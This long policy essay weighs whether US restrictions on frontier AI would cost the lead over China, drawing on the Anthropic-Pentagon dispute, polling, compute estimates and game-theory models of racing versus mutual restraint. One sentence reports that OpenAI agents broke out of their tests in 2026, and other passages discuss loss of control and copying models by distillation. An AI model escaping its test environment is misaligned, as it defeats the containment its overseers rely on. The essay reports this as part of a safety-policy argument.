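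On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter, because the law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its use. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but this ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The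 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in favor of presidents three times since 2018.

The courts partly restrained the government's punishment of Anthropic by stopping it from cutting the company off from customers with no connection to the military. They did not decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, because the cases were about how it treated a supplier. Congress could settle that but has passed no general law on either use. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

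Anthropic's refusal did not stop the government from getting what it wanted. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, with a "safety layer" that Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Anthropic survived and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller company might have given in. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

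The majority treated restrictions that a developer trains into its model as a possible danger to the military. A developer could face the same complaint if it trained its models to refuse illegal orders as a safeguard against coups. The Pentagon could fairly answer that it has demanded only lawful uses. But a refusal would matter most when the model and the department disagreed about whether an order was legal.

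Both sides have a point about democracy. A few executives should not decide what an elected government may do, particularly as they can change their minds or sell their companies. Nor should the government acquire powerful surveillance tools before the law has been updated to govern their use. Legislation would solve both problems, and its absence is a better reason to doubt American stewardship than anything either side did in the dispute.

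### What Americans want, and whether it matters

In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while nine percent wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose the rules. The result is more convincing because SCSP, a think tank that wants the United States to win the technological competition with China, had no obvious interest in it.

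The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development. The NBC exit poll of November 2026 suggests that many voters also care a good deal about AI, though some were probably thinking about how data centers affect electricity bills.

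These polls do not show that Americans would accept falling behind China. Most people in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and Gallup did not ask them to give that up when it asked about rules. People can agree to "slower" without having any particular delay in mind. The answers are good evidence that Americans support light restrictions such as safety tests, but weaker evidence that they support a long halt.

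The federal government has nevertheless done little of what the public wanted. After the Gallup survey, the administration tried to stop states from regulating AI and relied on voluntary promises from the companies. This may fit a wider pattern. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on federal policy independent of what rich people and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get the policies they want even if their preferences are not the cause.

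Officials in an accountable government may ignore a majority because they know about dangers it has not considered, and then defend that choice at the next election. The midterms were one such election, and the new Congress may act differently. But an election, like a congressional hearing, comes too late if people have already permanently lost control of an AI system. People who trust the United States with advanced AI because its government answers to voters therefore have a particular reason to take those voters' views on safety seriously now.

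### Why a flawed democracy may still be the better steward

China still poses the greater risk. Freedom House gave it 9 points out of 100 in its 2025 report, so the United States would score far higher even after a much steeper decline. Anthropic published its refusal, sued the government and won part of its case, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese company that publicly defied the military could hardly expect a court to protect it.

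The United States has also corrected serious abuses, though slowly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents to journalists. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Correcting an abuse after more than a decade is far better than never correcting it, but a similar delay may be too long for AI, whose abilities change within months.

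American elections do less to protect people in other countries, who cannot vote in them. The United States helped to overthrow Iran's government in 1953 and invaded Iraq in 2003 on the basis of false claims about Iraqi weapons. But from 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to impose its rule on the Soviet Union. That is the closest historical case to a decisive advantage, and it is somewhat reassuring, but it is imperfect evidence because the United States had few bombs at first and its people were tired of war.

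The risk that the United States will cease to be a democracy makes an American lead less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that American leaders with a decisive advantage would make their own rule permanent, and that this would be as bad as Chinese domination. An American victory would then be worth about a fifth less to that person than if democracy were certain to survive. The United States could reduce the danger by checking models for secret loyalties and by passing laws on domestic surveillance and military AI. Some of these measures would restrict American developers, but they would also make an American lead more valuable.

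## Whether restriction would cost the United States its lead

Premise 4 is that if the United States restricted its developers, the lead would pass to an authoritarian state. That is true of a long enough halt but probably false of most other restrictions, provided the United States keeps most advanced chips out of China.

### Months ahead in models, further ahead in chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* puts the gap at about six months, and Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure because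 Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The gap looks smaller on benchmarks. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that Chinese models score within 2 or 3 percent of American ones. They could still be seven months behind, because scores bunch together near the top of a test and a few points can represent a great deal of work.

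The American advantage in compute is much larger, though estimates vary with what people count. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of the world's compute at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared only the leading laboratories, including the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, and estimated a ratio of about sixteen to one.

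IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute would, by itself, put American laboratories only about 13 months ahead, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. It also estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch measures. The distillation estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its own R1 model.

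Companies also use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, and use the rest to run experiments and serve customers. A country can therefore come close to the best model while running far fewer copies of its own. Lennart Heim of RAND expected in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year (*Chinese AI Will Match America's*). They did not, but his larger point was that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute even if they did. Parrack argues that even if the models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China.

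### What each kind of restriction would cost

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the writer Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the lightest restrictions, such as California's SB 53. He counted mainly the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities. He put the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and from these assumed that a large company would spend $25 million. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People who work in AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He allowed perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, which he expected to include outside audits and chips that report their location.

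Alexander assumed that the United States has ten times China's compute. If safety rules add 2 percent to the cost of training, the largest model the United States can train falls from ten times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times. IFP's estimate equates a sixteenfold advantage with a 13-month lead, and at that rate the rules would shorten the US lead by about three days.

Alexander's figures are rough and come partly from informal conversations. They also reflect the expense of complying better than the delay. A rule that holds back a finished model for three months costs three months of sales, even if the test is cheap. Laws can also become stricter. Alexander considers a case where his estimate is off by a factor of ten and there are ten such requirements. Training would then cost twice as much, and the tenfold advantage would shrink to fivefold. He worries more about laws on how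 people use AI, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which called for yearly discrimination checks by schools, hospitals and businesses. Such laws could slow adoption, where he thinks China has its best chance of winning.

Holding finished models back for testing costs a company revenue, but the country need not lose its lead, because the company can keep improving the model in the meantime. ChinaTalk argues that the real gap between American and Chinese models might even widen. If learning from American models speeds Chinese developers up by about six months, and American companies wait an extra six months to release theirs, Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from during the delay. Customers would see a smaller difference between American and Chinese products, although the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

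Licensing could reduce the American lead more, because a developer that needs permission to train has to stop work and wait for it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, would ban developers from proceeding until a neutral third party certified their safety, using evidence at least as detailed as that required for nuclear power and commercial flight. American nuclear regulators have taken years to approve a single reactor design. If AI licensing took that long, the United States would lose its whole lead, but a decision within a month would hardly reduce it.

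A speed limit on self-improvement would restrict developers more than testing but less than a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress for a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. He proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14. If developers began a new generation every six months and got nothing done during a 90-day wait, six months of progress would take nine, and an eight-month lead over China would be gone in two years. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older models.

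The government could also cap the compute that companies use for research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the American laboratory gave up half its research compute, it would lose about 30 percent of its speed but still be about 30 percent faster than the Chinese one. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that such limits would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

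Such a cap would be riskier if China combined its laboratories. Four Chinese laboratories of the size Parrack describes would together have slightly more compute than the American laboratory, even before any cap. American companies could pool their compute too, but antitrust law and their own rivalry would make that harder.

### How long a paused leader would stay ahead

A full halt would shrink the American lead more than any other restriction. Suppose American developers stop at some level of capability, and a Chinese developer with a tenth of their compute tries to reach it. If the Chinese developer cannot get more chips, it has to wait until researchers learn how to reach that level with a tenth of the compute.

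In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.3 halvings, so the Chinese developer would need about 27 months. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, which would shorten the wait to about 15 months. An older CNAS projection that training costs would fall a thousandfold over five years implies 20 months, but part of that fall comes from better chips, which China cannot freely buy.

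The example leaves out several things that would help China. If the Chinese developer also doubled its compute every year, the 15 months would fall to 11. It could speed up further by copying the paused American models. In practice, Chinese developers now reach a given level seven to nine months after American ones, so they would probably catch up during a pause of about that length. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would use up most of today's lead, and a year-long halt would probably eliminate it.

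The estimate also omits factors that favor the United States. American laboratories make many of the efficiency improvements that Chinese ones use, so a halt that included research would slow those improvements for everyone. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the 15 months would become 25. Overtaking is harder than catching up, because a developer in front has nobody to copy. Once the halt ended, American companies would still have several times as much compute as Chinese ones and could try to retake the lead. This is reassuring only if China could not turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage.

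### Why an American slowdown might slow China too

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. These developers read American research, distill American models and copy methods that American companies have already paid to test. They can also buy training data and practice environments for agents a few months later, at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that without these benefits China would be 13 or 14 months behind the United States.

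Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese companies had copied its models by collecting about 16 million exchanges with them, and in September it attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Moonshot denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributed them to a new design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

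Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these defenses reduce the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access through foreign accounts. When a model writes software, its code and the steps it takes remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, so a Chinese developer can train on those.

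Either continued Chinese copying of American AI or an end to it would help the case for restriction, but supporters cannot count both benefits at once. If the copying continues, Chinese progress depends on American progress, so an American slowdown will slow China as well. If American companies stop the copying, the American lead should grow, but China will then advance at its own speed whatever the United States does.

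Graylin doubts that Chinese developers are so dependent. He argues that most of the recent gains come from better methods, not more compute, and that compute shortages forced companies such as DeepSeek to find those methods. ChinaTalk answers that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. The newsletter mtslive argues in *America First* that slowing American laboratories would slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. The United States has not slowed down for long enough to test it.

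The American lead also depends on preventing theft, because a spy who stole a model's weights could erase it overnight. Parrack argues that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government, and that a slower pace would give them time to improve security. If companies used the time that way, a restriction might preserve more of the lead than it lost.

### Chip sales matter more than safety rules

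The largest threat to the American lead is the sale of American chips to China. Using IFP's projections, Alexander calculated that unrestricted sales of advanced chips would cut the American compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. He estimated that safety rules would cause a loss of only 2 percent. He noted that David Sacks, a fierce critic of AI safety regulation, had worked to weaken export controls.

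Chinese companies have often gotten around the existing controls. Mint, citing IFP, reports that they get nearly a quarter of their compute by renting it in other countries and another fifth from smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strictly enforcing the controls and ending licensed sales would raise the American advantage in 2027 from six times to twelve.

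The rule on rented chips that Washington issued in November 2026 seems to be having an effect. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release and may not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its foreign compute, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. These are early reports from unnamed sources, and companies that want the rule relaxed have reason to exaggerate the damage. But the president of Tencent, a much larger company, also told analysts that training would slow.

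The controls may become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. Graylin mentions a Chinese food delivery company that trained a large model entirely on Huawei chips, only a few months behind American models. But Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Rhodium Group's forecast for 2030 under strict enforcement ranges from a fivefold American advantage if Chinese chipmaking does well to a seventeenfold one if it does not. If the United States wants to use its lead for safety, the next two or three years are a better time than the 2030s.

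### Whether China is racing for the same goal

Chinese policy concentrates on putting AI to use. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described national programs, including AI Plus, that aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Graylin says Beijing wants AI good enough for as much of industry as possible, and that only one or two Chinese laboratories share Silicon Valley's ambition to build human-level AI. He calls the belief that China would win if America slowed down "complete BS". His main evidence is that China already requires more of AI companies than the United States or Europe does, and that this has not held them back much.

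Alexander also thinks that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence. He argues that if they did, they would be unlikely to accept being a year or two behind. He describes their strategy as staying close behind in AI models while trying to win in robots, drones and factories.

Critics of this view can point to Chinese companies. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's best by early 2027, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". Governments can also change their minds. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security, the Communist Party had a clear path to being competitive once it understood how powerful the technology would be. Chan noted that China's military and security agencies have wanted better AI for years.

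China's goal matters less to premise 4 than both sides suppose. A company that only wants to sell useful software still has to train good models, so Chinese developers would keep advancing during an American halt. Beijing's priorities do affect how China would react to a modest American slowdown. A government that cares mainly about factories has little reason to concentrate all its chips in one project to overtake the United States, at least until it decides that having the best model brings military power.

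The United States could also lose ground in areas other than the frontier. Leavy points out that China already leads in models that anyone may download and modify, and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. He objects that Amodei's plan would stop American companies from competing there, because nobody can recall a model once the public has it. This is a real drawback of rules that require an owner to be able to withdraw a model, but tests before release would burden open models much less.

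### Spending the lead on safety

Carlsmith distinguishes burning a lead, in which a developer slows down but stays ahead, from dropping out of the race, in which it slows down even though it will fall behind. A developer can burn its lead without anyone else's agreement, but it gains only as much time as the lead contains. Amodei writes that the best American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors well before China passed it. A law that bound every American company would let them use the whole national lead.

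The plan that Amodei published in September 2026 has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because some such agreements are legally difficult.
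3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The first two steps do not depend on China, so Amodei limits how far they may go. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists the measures he asks for: no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and action against unauthorized distillation.

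Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the American lead at only six to twelve months. To gain that time, the United States would have to reach the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible, or China would have to slow down too. If Chinese developers depend on American models, an American delay would also slow them. If they lost half a month for every month of American delay, the same lead would allow twice as much delay.

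Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that Washington will ever consider its lead large enough to slow down. She asked people there how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. Congress could reduce this danger by deciding in advance how much delay a given lead would justify.

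### Whether anyone does spend it

Anthropic has thought a great deal about giving up a lead for safety, so its record is a useful test. It used to promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

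The new policy reflects the idea that a company can give up a lead by slowing down only if it has one. It also supports Anthropic's claim that close competition discourages caution. But it allows the company to continue when its safeguards are inadequate and its rivals are close, which is when the danger would be greatest. Nobody outside the company can enforce even the promise that remains.

Nine months later Anthropic did delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei describes. Anthropic was also losing time to American competitors, since Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.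 In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is skeptical of Amodei's claim that the company has often sacrificed its commercial lead for its mission. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice.

OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to pauses and a canceled release because its agents had broken out of their tests. Stopping was better than carrying on, but OpenAI had not set that time aside before anything went wrong. American models have been ahead since before the 2023 pause letter, and in that time the federal government has adopted no binding restriction that uses any of the lead.

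The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but hardly anyone followed him and the work did not slow down. The war against Japan gave the government another reason to finish the bomb, just as profit and military advantage would be reasons to keep building AI after the fear of China had faded.

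## Weighing a worse winner against a greater risk of catastrophe

Premise 5 compares a world under authoritarian leadership, which most people would presumably survive, with a loss of control that could kill everyone. Putting both harms on the same scale helps test the premise. The probabilities and values in this section are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

On a scale where a catastrophic loss of control is worth 0 and a world order led by the United States is worth 1, a rival-led order is worth some number v. A person can find her own v by imagining a choice between a rival-led order for certain and a gamble that yields either an American-led order or catastrophe. If she would be indifferent when the gamble offers a 70 percent chance of the American-led order, her v is 0.7. Her v is close to 1 if she would accept hardly any risk of extinction to avoid Chinese leadership,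 and 0 if she thinks Chinese leadership would be as bad as extinction.

The value of Chinese dominance, v, is measured relative to an American-led order, which is set at 1 but need not be ideal. The danger that American leaders would make their own rule permanent makes that order less valuable and so raises v. For example, a one in five chance of an American dictatorship as bad as Chinese dominance would raise a v of 0.4 to about 0.45. Evidence about repression and foreign ambitions helps in choosing v, but reasonable people can choose very different numbers from the same evidence.

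### How enmity makes everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that can trade safety for speed in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

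A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, it gets 1 minus a number that the paper calls "enmity", so enmity is 1 − v. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, but a disaster becomes more likely if it does. The better chance of winning matters more to a team with more enmity, and a team that doesn't mind losing gains nothing from it. Each team keeps cutting until the two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all choose a safety level of µ/(en), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and µ is the largest possible difference in skill. If the formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

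With two teams and a µ of 0.5, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.25, or a 75 percent chance of disaster. Lowering the enmity to 0.5 reduces that chance to 50 percent, and lowering it to 0.25 eliminates it. Because both teams cut safety by the same amount, neither gains an advantage, and each still has an even chance of winning.

The result is even more relevant to the United States and China when the teams know each other's skill. The highest safety level the leader can then maintain is its lead divided by enmity. If it were more careful, the team behind would find it worthwhile to take enough risk to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 if enmity is 1, but 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

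Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but this calculation depends only on how much the follower fears losing. If the United States is ahead, Chinese fear of American domination limits how careful American laboratories can be. Officials who say the winner will take everything may therefore make their country's lead less useful for safety.

The paper also finds that more competitors usually make a disaster more likely, and that knowledge of the teams' skill can too. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 75 to 83 percent if the teams learn each other's skill. But the model assumes that the teams understand the danger and cannot make agreements.

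### When both countries might hold back

In March 2026 Carlsmith gave a simple example in which the United States and a rival could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if the United States builds it first and 60 percent if the rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent and the resulting order is somewhere between an American-led and a rival-led one.

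If the rival holds back and the United States rushes, the United States has a 50 percent chance of getting an American-led order, so rushing is worth 0.5. If both hold back, the world has a 90 percent chance of surviving under a shared order. If that order's value is midway between those of an American-led order, 1, and a rival-led order, v, then holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. This is more than 0.5 whenever v is greater than 1/9. In this case, the United States should hold back even if it thinks a rival-led order would be nearly as bad as extinction.

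If the rival rushes and the United States holds back, the United States gets a rival-led order with a probability of 40 percent, which is worth 0.4v. If the United States also rushes, it gets 0.5 if it wins and still gets 0.4v if it loses, so rushing is better for any v up to 1. The table shows what each combination is worth to the United States if v is 0.5 and both countries are equally likely to win when both rush.

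| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| United States rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Here each country does best by copying the other, as in the middle range of Grace's game. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. A hunter should wait for the stag if he trusts the others to stay, and otherwise go after the hare. People often describe the AI race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

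Players in a stag hunt mainly need enough confidence in each other to cooperate, whereas those in a prisoner's dilemma need some outside pressure. With the values in the table, the United States should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same. The required confidence falls to 23 percent if v is 0.8 and rises to 84 percent if v is 0.2. A low opinion of the rival's system of government does not rule out mutual restraint here, but it makes holding back a worse bet.

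The rival has its own v, the value it places on an American-led order. If it accepted the same risk estimates, it would get 0.4 by rushing alone and at least 0.45 by joining in restraint, even if it thought American leadership was as bad as extinction. So it would have good reason to hold back if it believed the United States would too.

Carlsmith points out that restraint could even be the best choice for each country whatever the other does. This would be the case if each country's project brought its own danger, so that a second project substantially increased the total risk. But the game could also be worse than a stag hunt, since a government that dismisses the danger won't want a mutual slowdown. And if each country expects the other to defect, both may defect for that reason.

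A more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic pattern. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that a country can only race or pause. Its formulas use a different scale, but they can be converted to v. When two countries are evenly matched and fairly sure what it would take to build superintelligence, both should race if v is below about 0.61. Between 0.61 and 0.90, they are in a stag hunt. Above 0.90, each should pause whatever the other does.

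The country that is behind needs a higher v to agree to a pause, because it has more to gain by cutting corners. If the United States had a 70 percent chance of winning, it should match a Chinese pause whenever it valued a Chinese-led order at more than 0.36, while China should match an American pause only if it valued an American-led order at more than 0.72. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. But anyone can check the algebra, which also gives opponents of a pause an argument, because at a risk of 15 percent a country needs a much less gloomy view of its rival to hold back than it does in Carlsmith's example.

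### When the rival will not hold back

American opponents of restriction usually imagine a different situation, in which the United States stops and China continues. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if both countries race, q the chance that the United States wins that race, and c the risk of catastrophe if China proceeds alone.

If the United States stops, it gets a rival-led order with probability 1 − c, so stopping is worth (1 − c)v. If it races, it avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − r and then gets its own order with probability q or the rival's with probability 1 − q, so racing is worth (1 − r)[q + (1 − q)v].

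The difference between these two amounts has a gain and a loss. By stopping, the United States gains (r − c)v. This is the additional chance that the world survives, multiplied by the value of the order it survives under. The United States loses q(1 − r)(1 − v), which is its chance of winning safely multiplied by how much better an American-led order would be. Premise 5 is true of a complete unilateral stop when the loss is larger than the gain. Stopping is better when

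v > q(1 − r) / [(1 − c) − (1 − q)(1 − r)].

If the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent when both countries race and 40 percent when the rival goes on alone, and the United States would have a 70 percent chance of winning the race, the threshold is 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58. Someone who values a rival-led order at 0.7 should therefore want the United States to stop, while someone who values that order at 0.5 should want the United States to race. The table keeps the American chance of winning at 70 percent and changes the risks.

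| Risk if both race | Risk if the rival proceeds alone | Stopping is better if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.58 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 60% | 60% | never |
| 20% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.99 |

The United States can gain from stopping alone only if doing so lowers the risk of catastrophe, meaning that c is below r. If c equals r, stopping only lets somebody else win. If c is higher, stopping makes both the winner and the risk worse. This holds however large the risk is. For example, a 90 percent chance of extinction is not a reason to stop alone if the chance would still be 90 percent afterward.

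Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops a theory in which a race is already under way and a country faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it waits or goes ahead. Because the risk is the same either way, it cancels out of the decision, and making the catastrophe worse gives countries no more reason to wait. Countries then race even when the expected result is bad for them. Tan calls these conditions a "suicide region" and predicts that smaller AI disasters would not end the race.

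The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that waiting does nothing for safety. An American halt could make the rival safer in several ways. A Chinese laboratory with no close competitor would have less reason to hurry. It would also lose the new American models it copies, and it might gain published American safety research. But if Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, removing the more careful competitor could raise the risk. That is why rushing comes out ahead in Carlsmith's own figures when the rival rushes.

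Grace constructed a case in which publishing safety work is the better choice even when the risk of doom is low. The rival puts all its effort into speed. If the United States did the same, it would have an even chance of winning, and AI built without safety work would have a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The rival is also a little more likely than the United States to establish something terrible if it wins. But half of the benefit of American safety work reaches the rival. In this model the United States does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it would then certainly lose the race, because a fairly safe rival victory is worth more than an unsafe American one.

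Grace says that her models are flawed in many ways, and this one depends heavily on the rival using the safety research that the United States publishes. A Chinese company might ignore a method that made its model slower or more expensive. But people can investigate whether foreign laboratories adopt American safety research, and the answer would be more useful to this argument than another general estimate of the danger.

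### Restrictions that keep the United States in the race

The calculation above is for a country that gives up completely, but under most proposed restrictions the United States would lose only part of its lead. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits the option of developing AI with more attention to safety. They expect this option to be best only in a narrow range of conditions, but simple arithmetic suggests the range could be fairly wide.

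Suppose a testing rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 60 to 50 percent and the American chance of winning from 70 to 65 percent. The chance that the United States wins and the world survives then rises from 28 to 32.5 percent, so the rule would be worth having even if a rival-led order were no better than extinction. Let v be the value of a rival-led order on a scale where extinction is 0 and an American-led order is 1. The rule would be worth having unless v were below about −0.8, which would make a rival-led order far worse than extinction.

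A badly designed rule can fail the same test. If it cut the risk only from 60 to 58 percent but lowered the American chance of winning from 70 to 50 percent, it would be worthwhile only for somebody with a v above 0.78. The case for a particular restriction therefore depends mainly on how much safety it provides for the amount of the lead it uses. A rule that uses a few days of an eight-month lead needs to reduce the risk only slightly, while a long halt has to reduce it a great deal.

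### If catastrophe is very unlikely

The case for a large sacrifice is much weaker if the risk is low. If the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent when both countries race and 1 percent when China continues alone, the United States should stop only if v is above 0.986. Someone with a v that high would not accept even a 1.5 percent risk of catastrophe to replace a Chinese-led order with an American one. Many people would accept that risk, so anyone who thinks the danger is this small has a good reason to oppose a unilateral halt.

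Mutual restraint also becomes harder to justify. If the United States would face a 5 percent risk by building first and a 1 percent risk if neither country rushed, it should match the rival's restraint only if v is above about 0.92. If v is lower, the United States does better by rushing alone, as in an ordinary arms race. Even a light rule is justified only if it reduces the American chance of winning very little. Halving a 2 percent risk is worth giving up at most 1.7 percentage points of that chance if v is 0.5, and at most 0.7 points if v is 0.

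An important objection to dismissing low risks of extinction is that so many future lives could be at stake. The philosopher Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity could last another million years at about its present population, which would mean roughly 100 trillion future lives. Even a one in a million chance of extinction would then carry an expected loss of 100 million lives. He admits that these figures are guesses, but the general point that the future could contain a vast number of people does not depend on getting them right.

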